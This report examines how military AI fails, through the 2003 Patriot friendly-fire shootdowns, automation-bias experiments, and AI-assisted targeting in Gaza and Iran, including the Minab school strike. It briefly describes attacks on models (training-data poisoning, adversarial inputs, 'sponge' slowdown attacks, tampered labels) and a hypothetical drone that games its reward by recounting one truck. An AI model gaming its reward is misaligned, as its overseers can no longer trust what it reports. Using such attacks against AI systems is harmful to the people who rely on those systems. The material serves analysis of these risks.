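# How AI fails in military and intelligence use: unclear attribution, spoofing, deception and decisions too fast for human control

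## The control loop and four ways it fails

Artificial intelligence (AI) in military and intelligence work means software that does part of what soldiers and analysts used to do by eye and judgement, such as picking out vehicles in satellite photographs, separating a radio signal from noise, summarising reports, forecasting an enemy's next move, or steering a drone after its radio link fails. Most recent systems rest on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples rather than being given them by a programmer. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) describes platforms in Ukraine that already turn sensor data into targeting suggestions in real time. Many such programs are decision-support systems, which rank, summarise or recommend while a human formally decides.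 Others steer, jam or shoot by themselves, within limits that someone set beforehand.

Four kinds of failure recur: nobody can establish who or what acted, a receiver accepts a false signal as real, an opponent leads people or machines to a false belief, or decisions happen too fast for the people who should check them. An air-defence battery is a convenient example for examining all four because its work is quick and has few steps.

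### One turn of the loop

The battery guards an airfield. In the sensing step, its radar scans the sky and software joins successive echoes into a track, a moving point with a position, height, speed and heading. In the interpreting step, a second program compares the track with patterns it has learned, takes into account any identification signal the object sends, and attaches a label such as "airliner" or "hostile aircraft", usually with a confidence score. An operator reads the label and approves or refuses an engagement. If she approves, the battery launches a missile. The radar then scans again to detect the result, and the cycle restarts.

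The control loop is this repeated cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting, with a point at which a human can check or stop it. Military writers also use "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The control loop is broader because it includes work that doesn't involve weapons. For example, an intelligence service collects reports, a language model condenses them, an official reads the summary and a ship changes course. The loop also describes an AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, although an agent may repeat the cycle hundreds of times before a human checks its work.

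False signals enter at the sensing step. Spoofing means faking a signal or an identity so that a receiver accepts it as authentic. For example, an enemy aircraft might answer the battery's electronic challenge with a friendly code. The later steps may then work correctly and still produce the wrong answer.

Deception includes spoofing and anything else that misleads an opponent's people or machines, such as a dummy aircraft or a forged radio message that warns the crew that a raid is coming. An opponent can also tamper with the examples used to train the classifier, or use an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that the model misreads it. Most of these methods cause errors at the interpreting step, but the forged message goes straight to the operator.

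Speed does harm when the operator has to decide. She has only a few seconds to respond after the label arrives, and she approves because there is no time to do anything else.

After an attack, attribution means establishing who carried it out, on whose orders, and whether anybody intended it. If an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country may not know whether the shot was a deliberate signal from the other government or an accident. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre raise this problem in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They note that the problem is old, because soldiers also depart from what their political leaders want. Autonomy makes it harder, since it may be unclear whether any human intended the action.

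### Who can stop it

A system with a human in the loop acts only if a human approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a human stops it. If the operator has fainted, misunderstood her screen or stepped away, a missile battery with a human on the loop will still fire. The US Army's Patriot missile system had a human on the loop in 2003, when its crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

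We can't tell from either phrase whether the human checks anything. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, define a human in the loop as someone who takes an active part and must personally set off the action. They argue that the role can shrink to endorsing outputs the decision-maker can neither understand nor audit. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where she follows a wrong recommendation.

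There may also be more than one loop. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and that each is likely to build its own AI systems. A president in a crisis could face several AI assessments that contradict one another. The president would at least see the disagreement, which a single merged recommendation would hide.

### The time budget

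A check takes time, and the loop allows only a limited amount. The time budget runs from a warning or recommendation to the last moment when a decision can still affect the outcome. For the air-defence battery, this budget can be calculated.

An object 60 km away that flies straight at the airfield at 300 metres a second arrives after 60,000 ÷ 300 = 200 seconds. The crew does not have 200 seconds to think. Suppose the radar needs 20 seconds to form a reliable track and the software needs 10 more to classify it. Suppose also that the crew wants to hit the object no closer than 15 km from the airfield. The object reaches that line after 45,000 ÷ 300 = 150 seconds. An interceptor that averages 750 metres a second needs 20 seconds to fly there, so the last useful moment to fire is second 130. Take off the 30 seconds for detection and classification, and 100 seconds remain for judgement. (Only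 the arithmetic is meant seriously here: the figures are assumptions and describe no real battery.)

In general form:

time for judgement = (D − d) ÷ v − d ÷ u − s

D is the distance at which the radar first picks up the object, d the distance at which the interceptor must meet it, v the object's speed, u the interceptor's speed, and s the time in seconds that detection and classification take. Small changes in the situation have large effects on the result.

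| Situation | Object reaches the 15 km line | Last moment to fire | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, first seen at 60 km | 150 s | 130 s | 100 s |
| 600 m/s, first seen at 60 km | 75 s | 55 s | 25 s |
| 300 m/s, first seen at 30 km | 50 s | 30 s | 0 s |

Doubling the speed cuts the operator's time by three quarters, because the machine steps and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. An object that flies low and stays hidden behind the horizon until it is 30 km away leaves her no time.

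Whether the time budget is enough depends on how long a proper check takes. Suppose the operator needs a minute to radio the aircraft, check a neighbouring radar's data and look at the flight plans. She can do this in 100 seconds, but if she has only 25, she is still formally in the loop with only the label on her screen to go on.

The operator's check tends to take longest when something unusual is going on. Puscas notes that people who have watched a reliable system for hours find it very hard to become alert in a crisis. An operator far from the weapon may also take much longer to realize that someone has tampered with it. An opponent can also deliberately reduce the time available for the check. Puscas describes "sponge" attacks, inputs that make a neural network use more energy and slow the hardware it runs on. If such an attack delayed classification by 30 seconds, the operator in the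 first row of the table would lose 30 of her 100 seconds, even though nobody had fooled the classifier.

Software that cuts classification from ten seconds to one could give the operator nine more seconds to decide, but her commanders may prefer to fire nine seconds sooner.

### Fault, deception and human error

If the battery shoots down an airliner, the cause may be a fault. For example, the classifier may have been trained on airliners in level flight but never on one in a steep emergency descent. Engineers call this brittleness, and it can affect a system that performs very well in the conditions it was trained on. A badly specified task can also cause a fault. Puscas imagines a drone whose software earns a reward for each military truck it detects, and which learns to circle one truck and count it repeatedly.

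The cause may equally be deception, if an opponent gave the airliner a hostile signature or corrupted the classifier's training data. Or it may be human error, if the screen showed "unknown" and the operator took it for "hostile".

In every case, a radar station across the border records the same launch and the same wreck. The evidence that could distinguish these cases is in the software logs, training data and voice recordings of the side that fired. That side has reasons to keep them secret, since they reveal how the system works, and its government may prefer to blame enemy interference rather than a badly trained crew. The side that fired may not know the cause itself. Kunertova writes that as AI-enabled systems grow more complex, accidents become a normal result of that complexity, and foreign interference becomes difficult to tell from system failure. Participants in a workshop she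 draws on thought that autonomy also gives a state that did order an attack a plausible way to deny it.

The causes also combine. In one of Puscas's hypothetical incidents, an armed drone hunts a convoy of military vehicles. An intruder has secretly changed the categories "enemy" and "non-enemy" in the drone's data, so the software labels civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence, and remote operators under time pressure approve the strike. An investigator could correctly blame the intruder, the operators or the time pressure. In her other version, the intruder cannot get into the system, so paints military insignia on the buses instead. The operators notice and hold their fire, then switch off the recognition software. The opponent still benefits, because the crew now distrusts its equipment and needs more time to find the real convoy.

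In another of her scenarios, with no attacker involved, a reconnaissance drone's navigation software fails over broken terrain, and the drone strays across a contested border at a tense moment. The neighbouring state may well see this as a provocation and shoot.

Some harmful acts fit none of these causes neatly. CNAS describes autonomous systems that follow their programming exactly but don't do what the commander would have wanted from a human in the same position. A lieutenant can follow an order to defend a territorial claim but not start a war. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre judged that even the most advanced AI could not understand guidance that broad. That judgement is now dated. Two years later, Puscas already thought that large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text, might supply some of the missing context. A model that can interpret such an order may still apply it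 badly.

The distinctions matter in law as well as in diplomacy. Erskine and Miller summarise work by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who describes three cases in which an autonomous system wrongly starts a war: a "Flawed System", a "Poisoned System" and a "Competitive AI System". She asks what care a state must have taken beforehand to escape international responsibility. In one scenario, part of the problem is that an underwater vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot as a warning.

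### How researchers have sorted the failures

UNIDIR's taxonomy starts from causes. Its first cluster covers the risks of the technology, which are safety risks (unintended failures such as brittleness), cybersecurity risks (deliberate attacks) and the risks of human–machine interaction (including automation bias). These correspond closely to fault, deception and human error. Puscas distinguishes attacks on confidentiality, which extract information about a model, from attacks on integrity, which corrupt its training data or inputs, and attacks on availability, which slow or stop it.

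The second cluster covers consequences for global security: miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. A flawed intelligence summary may lead a government to misjudge its adversary, and a misjudgement may make a conflict worse. AI may also help new weapons, or the software for them, to spread. Inadvertent escalation usually means that a conflict grows more severe although neither side intended it to. Puscas defines the term more narrowly. She excludes accidents, such as a misused weapon, and includes only cases in which a state does something on purpose, thinks it harmless, and crosses a line that matters to the other side. She notes that wars from inadvertent escalation have been fairly rare because frightened leaders have usually looked for a way out, but she worries that automated systems would not do the same.

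The taxonomy has no separate category for speed, which appears as a factor that aggravates the other risks. It has no category for attribution either, so it helps classify a failure once someone knows the cause, but is less useful to a foreign ministry that has to decide what to do before then.

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper begins with speed. It borrows the terms battlefield "singularity", from Chinese scholars, and "hyperwar", from some Americans, for combat that moves faster than humans can control. The paper argues that if one side's machines decide faster, the other side feels pressure to hand over decisions as well, even if it would rather not and even if the machines decide badly. Once both have done so, a stray shot or a mistaken strike, which happen in every war, can escalate the fighting before anyone steps in. The extreme case is a hypothetical "flash war", in which interacting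 automated systems escalate a conflict before humans can intervene. Ending a war also becomes harder, since a drone without a radio link cannot receive the order to stop. Horowitz and Scharre recall that armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812, because the news travelled slowly.

The CNAS paper's most useful point is that all this could happen with equipment in perfect working order. The paper also describes two other groups of risk. The first comes from the limits of the technology, and competition makes it worse when states cut testing short for fear that a rival will deploy first. The second comes from particular missions, such as early warning of nuclear attack, where there are hardly any real cases for a program to learn from. Horowitz and Scharre call talk of an AI arms race overblown and allow that better intelligence might make some wars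 less likely. Their scheme has no separate category for tampering by an opponent. They mention vulnerabilities, but mostly as a matter of immature technology.

Erskine and Miller study how AI affects the decision to go to war rather than its use on the battlefield, and they list four "complications". First, machines displace human judgement, which upsets deterrence and can escalate a conflict. Second, people defer to machines and lose their own skills. Third, opaque systems leave a state unable to explain why it went to war. Fourth, AI changes the institutions that use it, including their chains of command, a change that the crew of a missile battery could easily miss. None of the four deals specifically with outside interference, and they concede that much of their subject is still speculative.

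Kunertova's study focuses on interference. She divides AI into data, algorithms and computing power, adds the human, and examines how an adversary might attack each. Her interviewees and workshop participants thought the human was the most vulnerable part, because people are exposed to phishing, cognitive bias and the loss of skills. They thought computing power was the least vulnerable. The attacks they considered most likely included blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms, feeding algorithms confusing information, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Most of these would have been familiar to a security officer twenty years ago.

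Her main claim is therefore that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences differ because once an alliance depends on AI to see, decide and act, an old technique can disable all three. She grants that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error and misperception.

Puscas disagrees, arguing that some security risks of AI are new because they come from how models learn, not from a defect in one product. A software company can often patch an ordinary flaw, but a flaw in a model may require retraining, and training a model to resist one attack can leave it weaker against another. Kunertova seems right about how attackers get in, and Puscas about how hard the flaws are to repair. Repair may matter more for the battery, because a crew that cannot trust its classifier for a month loses the help it was counting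 on.

They also differ over what makes a conflict escalate. Kunertova's workshop considered an imaginary attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. Participants concluded that the target, damage and casualties would decide the reaction, whether or not AI had guided the drones. Puscas cites research finding that the means also matter, because states see some technologies as more escalatory than others even when their effects are comparable. The workshop can't settle this disagreement because it was closed and considered only one invented attack.

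## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery. Patriot's computer compared each radar track with rules that engineers had written, and did not use machine learning. The incidents are still relevant to AI because investigators from two countries examined how soldiers supervised a weapon that could identify and shoot at targets on its own.

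A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the operators sit, and several launchers. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Semi-automatic mode keeps a human "in the loop", meaning that an operator must approve each engagement, while automatic mode puts a human "on the loop", meaning that an operator only supervises and can intervene.

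Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed that mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for step-by-step human control. Hawley heard reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came out of it confident in the system.

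### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. Its classification rules were based on an object's flight profile and whether the object answered an identification signal. The programmers had made these rules very broad to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

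The identification equipment failed on both the battery and the aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio exchange in which a ground station or aircraft sends a challenge and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery challenged the Tornado in Mode 4, the encrypted form, and received no reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had replied to any challenge during the flight.

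All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board thought this made the accident more likely. (If the power failure had silenced the Tornado's whole IFF set, the codes would have made no difference.)

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Those ten seconds may have been the last part of the minute, but the Ministry of Defence gives no breakdown. The crew could not easily ask for help because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

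According to the board, if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been hard because the crew believed a missile was about to hit their radar.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that officials at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, the device that sends the IFF reply. The British board treated the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or the way the Army used it.

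### The F-16

The next day an American pilot hit a Patriot battery with a real anti-radiation missile, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. AP carried CENTCOM's statement that the radar had locked on to the pilot's US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the lock as preparation for firing. An expert quoted there thought the pilot might have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one.

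Other pilots had lost patience with the Patriots by then. Trench Art's blog article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quotes an F-16 pilot who complained that the batteries were "locking us up on a regular basis". The Air Force maintained that the pilot who fired had not known the radar was American.

None of these accounts reports how the computer classified the F-16, what the crew saw, or how many seconds either side had. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, claimed that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16's IFF signal. It gave no source, so this is little better than a rumour. If it is true, nobody was at the console to veto a launch, and the computer identified the aircraft correctly by itself.

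### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley reports that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported CENTCOM's findings. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. Each report made the other operators more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. CENTCOM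 didn't explain how the operators had confused a jet with a much faster missile.

The agreement between the two Patriot batteries was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Both apply much the same rules to the same airspace, so whatever causes one to misidentify an aircraft may well cause the other to do so too.

Hawley gives a different account of the same launch, in which electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18.

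CENTCOM's account blames a wrong human decision, but in Hawley's account nobody decided to fire. Hawley's explains more, including how a jet could be mistaken for a missile. His team had also read the classified inquiry reports and interviewed people who knew the incidents. In a 2004 news story preserved by the AI Incident Database, a reporter embedded with a Patriot command post described screens that showed incoming missiles where nothing was flying. But Hawley was recalling the incident 14 years later, and this part of his account is hard to check against public sources. The US military took more than 20 months to publish its findings, even though the missile was its own and its own soldiers had fired it.

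Neither account reports what the jet's IFF did or exactly how long the operators had. If Hawley is right, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the track on the operators' screens did not belong to his aircraft.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The Board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to three shortfalls.

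One problem was Mode 4, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which "performed very poorly". Exercises had shown this for years, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". Another problem was poor communication between Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's ships, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

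The remaining shortfall was the way the Army ran the system. Operation was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The share of engagements that fall on friendly aircraft is:

F × p ÷ (F × p + M × q)

F is the number of friendly flights, p the chance of engaging any one of them by mistake, M the number of enemy missiles, and q the chance of engaging each missile. The two shootdowns make p about 1 in 20,500, which sounds excellent. With nine missiles and q at 1, the share is still 2 ÷ 11, or 18%, the rate that Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives for US units. To bring it down to 1%, p would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000. With 900 missiles instead of nine, the original error rate would give a share of only 0.2%.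 (The value of p is a rough average, since some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several.)

A crew that reasoned from these figures would have treated any "missile" on its screen as quite possibly a friendly aircraft, but crews were trained to assume that the missile was real.

### How operators lose the skill to intervene

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's organisation how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this kind of work, however conscientious they are.

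An operator who tracks aircraft by hand knows what is in the sky because she has been following each object. Once the computer does the tracking, she watches status displays that rarely show a problem. When something does go wrong, she notices it later than she would have if she were tracking by hand. She then has to work out what the other tracks are and why the computer chose its label, which can take most of the minute available.

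Over months, the operator also gets worse at classifying doubtful tracks herself, because she seldom practises it and gets little feedback on her judgement. Yet she needs to know more than the old manual operator did, since she must understand the software well enough to recognise when it is wrong. Simulators are of limited help because the unusual situations in which her judgement would matter are difficult to rehearse.

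The Army had added to the problem by reducing training and the experience level of its crews after 1991. In his 2007 report, Hawley describes a practice of placing inexperienced soldiers in key positions and a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but training did not cover this. The Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" and judged the weapon too lethal for crews with such limited training.

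For about 20 years, American policy had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. Automatic mode also gave the operator few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. Hawley therefore regards an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as a fully automated weapon. People can overrule a machine, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when a warning system falsely reported American missiles, but the Patriot crews would have had to go against their instructions and their unit's habits.

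Hawley has a stake in the matter, because he wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automatic mode and the Army ignored it. He concedes, though, that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will happen but not when or how many.

### Experiments on automation bias

The incidents can't show how common automation bias is, because nobody knows how often crews correctly overruled the computer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with a preregistered survey experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft on their own, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. This let the researchers see who deferred to the algorithm and who ignored it.

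The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience tended slightly to reject the algorithm's advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. How people used the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

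The authors assumed that soldiers would behave like everyone else in a task of this kind. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same experiment, and the researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging, though the researchers admit that they can't prove the training was responsible. The cadets were also volunteers taking an online survey of about 12 minutes, without the pressure of an apparent incoming missile.

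The Patriot crews knew their equipment far better than most of the 9,000 people knew AI, but they had learned to operate it without learning much about how it failed. In that respect, they may have been like the people who knew a little about AI. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research that found people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Patriot's success against Scuds in 1991 may therefore have made its operators less careful.

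Distrusting an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Why the Army kept automation, and what it changed

Hawley himself accepts the main argument for automatic mode. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, trusting the system too little is as dangerous as trusting it too much, because operators who insist on approving each shot will be overwhelmed and the missiles will get through.

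After White's death, the Air Force, which had authority over the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This tighter control made the batteries less useful against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for crews to get permission. Hawley thinks the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

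The argument is sound for a mass attack, but it doesn't justify how the Army used Patriot in 2003. The Tornado's crew died during a lull, when the battery had about a minute to assess a single suspicious track. Switching modes to suit the threat would partly help, but it would be difficult if future wars bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, as the Defense Science Board expected.

The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, connecting air-defence systems better and giving operators more control over major actions. British commanders asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that classified and matched tracks better.

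Training changed less. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. The Air Force still held the authority to fire. Similar mistakes recurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

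With a machine-learning classifier, the operator would face much the same difficulties. She would still have little practice and little time to catch rare errors, and because real targets would be few among thousands of friendly flights, a high share of alarms would still be false. Faults would be harder to find, because a trained model has no readable list of criteria like the one the British board examined and found too broad. However, a model trained on enough real flights might have distinguished a descending Tornado from a missile, which Patriot's broad rules did not.

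### Where the loop failed

In both shootdowns, the system or its operators first mistook an aircraft or interference for a missile, then did not correct the error when deciding whether to fire. In the F-16 incident, the clearest error was that the pilot apparently mistook an American radar for an enemy one.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act. To check the target properly, they would have had to reach headquarters through the relay or wait for the flight path to change, and no investigator published how long either would have taken. There are no comparable figures for the F-16 or the F/A-18. An operator can abort a Patriot in flight, but nobody caught either misclassification before the missile hit. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile, a recommendation Hawley called hindsight bias. CENTCOM decided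 against any punishment.

There is strong evidence that automation contributed to the Tornado shootdown, because the British board named the computer's criteria as a factor, but the failed transponder and missing communications also contributed. There is good evidence that the F/A-18 was misclassified, but the claim that automatic mode turned a preparatory order into a launch depends largely on Hawley. The evidence that automation contributed to the F-16 incident is weak.

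## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran, and the strike on the Minab school

The Patriot crews had little time because they thought a missile was flying at them. An army that draws up a list of targets chooses how fast to work, and in Gaza and Iran software made it possible to work very fast.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described one such program, Lavender, in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Early in the war, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By the same account, officers who checked a sample by hand found errors in about 10% of cases, and the army used the list anyway. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving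 a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list didn't belong there. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days, and his check would have caught a mistake only when Lavender had picked a woman. The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous and the software is secret, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

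### What Maven does along the kill chain

In Iran, the main American system was the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. This decision-support system combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

Analysts begin the kill chain years before a war by identifying buildings and bases that an enemy might use. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) records these sites in a database. Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping it current, as The Washington Post reported in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

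Maven comes between this stored intelligence and the later human reviews. During planning for Iran, it suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a proposed list and work out how each target served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told reporters that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

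Targeting specialists and lawyers then review the proposed targets, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. Crews launch the weapons, and AI tools help to assess the damage afterwards. So each target had a human in the loop, at least formally. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, which ran the American campaign, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

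The American version of Maven runs partly on Claude, a large language model from the company Anthropic. The Washington Post's sources credited the combination with turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. They didn't specify which of Maven's outputs came from Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day to Claude, but relies on earlier press reports for this. None of these accounts connects Claude to the Minab entry in particular. (The Trump administration was already replacing Claude at the time because of a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.)

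Pentagon officials say Maven neither selects nor removes targets independently, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. This is compatible with the Post's description, since software can rank entries that people wrote and other people will approve. But the ranking matters a great deal when staff have no time to look closely at every entry, because they will naturally take a high position on the list as a sign that somebody has already checked it.

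### A target every 86 seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

Suppose a full check takes one team four hours. The team would look at recent satellite images, search the other intelligence databases, consult public maps and websites, and pass the file to a lawyer. A thousand checks would take 4,000 team-hours. Finishing them in one day would require about 167 teams working around the clock, or 500 teams working eight-hour shifts.

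In general form:

teams = N × h ÷ T

N is the number of targets, h the hours one check takes, and T the hours available.

| Time available for 1,000 checks of four hours | Teams working around the clock |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 167 |
| 1 week | 24 |
| 30 days | 6 |

The four hours are an assumption, and a difficult site could take far longer. Even so, the table suggests that the rate of strikes alone doesn't prove people had too little time to check the targets. Planners can examine a building months before a war, whereas a Patriot crew can't examine a missile before the enemy launches it. The US armed forces could easily supply six teams for a month.

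The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. The Israeli military said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the attack. Taken literally, that may be only an hour or two for each of the thousands of sites they hit in the first days. But a person familiar with the planning told the Post that hundreds of locations were added to the target list in the final weeks.

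After the first day, the pace dropped. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, puts the total at 13,000 after one month. Those totals imply 400 to 450 targets a day, or about one every three and a half minutes. According to a less well documented comparison, American forces hit 2,000 targets in four days, but took about six months to hit as many in the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The two campaigns differed in their targets as well as their software. ISIS fighters moved around and hid among civilians, whereas many Iranian targets were buildings that had been in American files for years.

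Those files also needed checking, which previous experience suggests can be slow. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, American intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old target entries. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that they took more than a year to update the critical information. That is perhaps ten entries a day, while American forces struck about a hundred times as many targets on the first day in Iran.

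### How the school stayed in the target database

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Its building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in the Iranian military. The Post's analysis of satellite images found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that workers had added separate entrances by early 2016. Amnesty International dated the wall less precisely, to between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) gave the same range.

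Later signs that the site was a school were hard to mistake. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. Reuters documented in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst reviewing possible future targets noticed the changes and entered a note in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the official database the armed forces use to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the entry. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst recognised the building as a probable school and told one other person.

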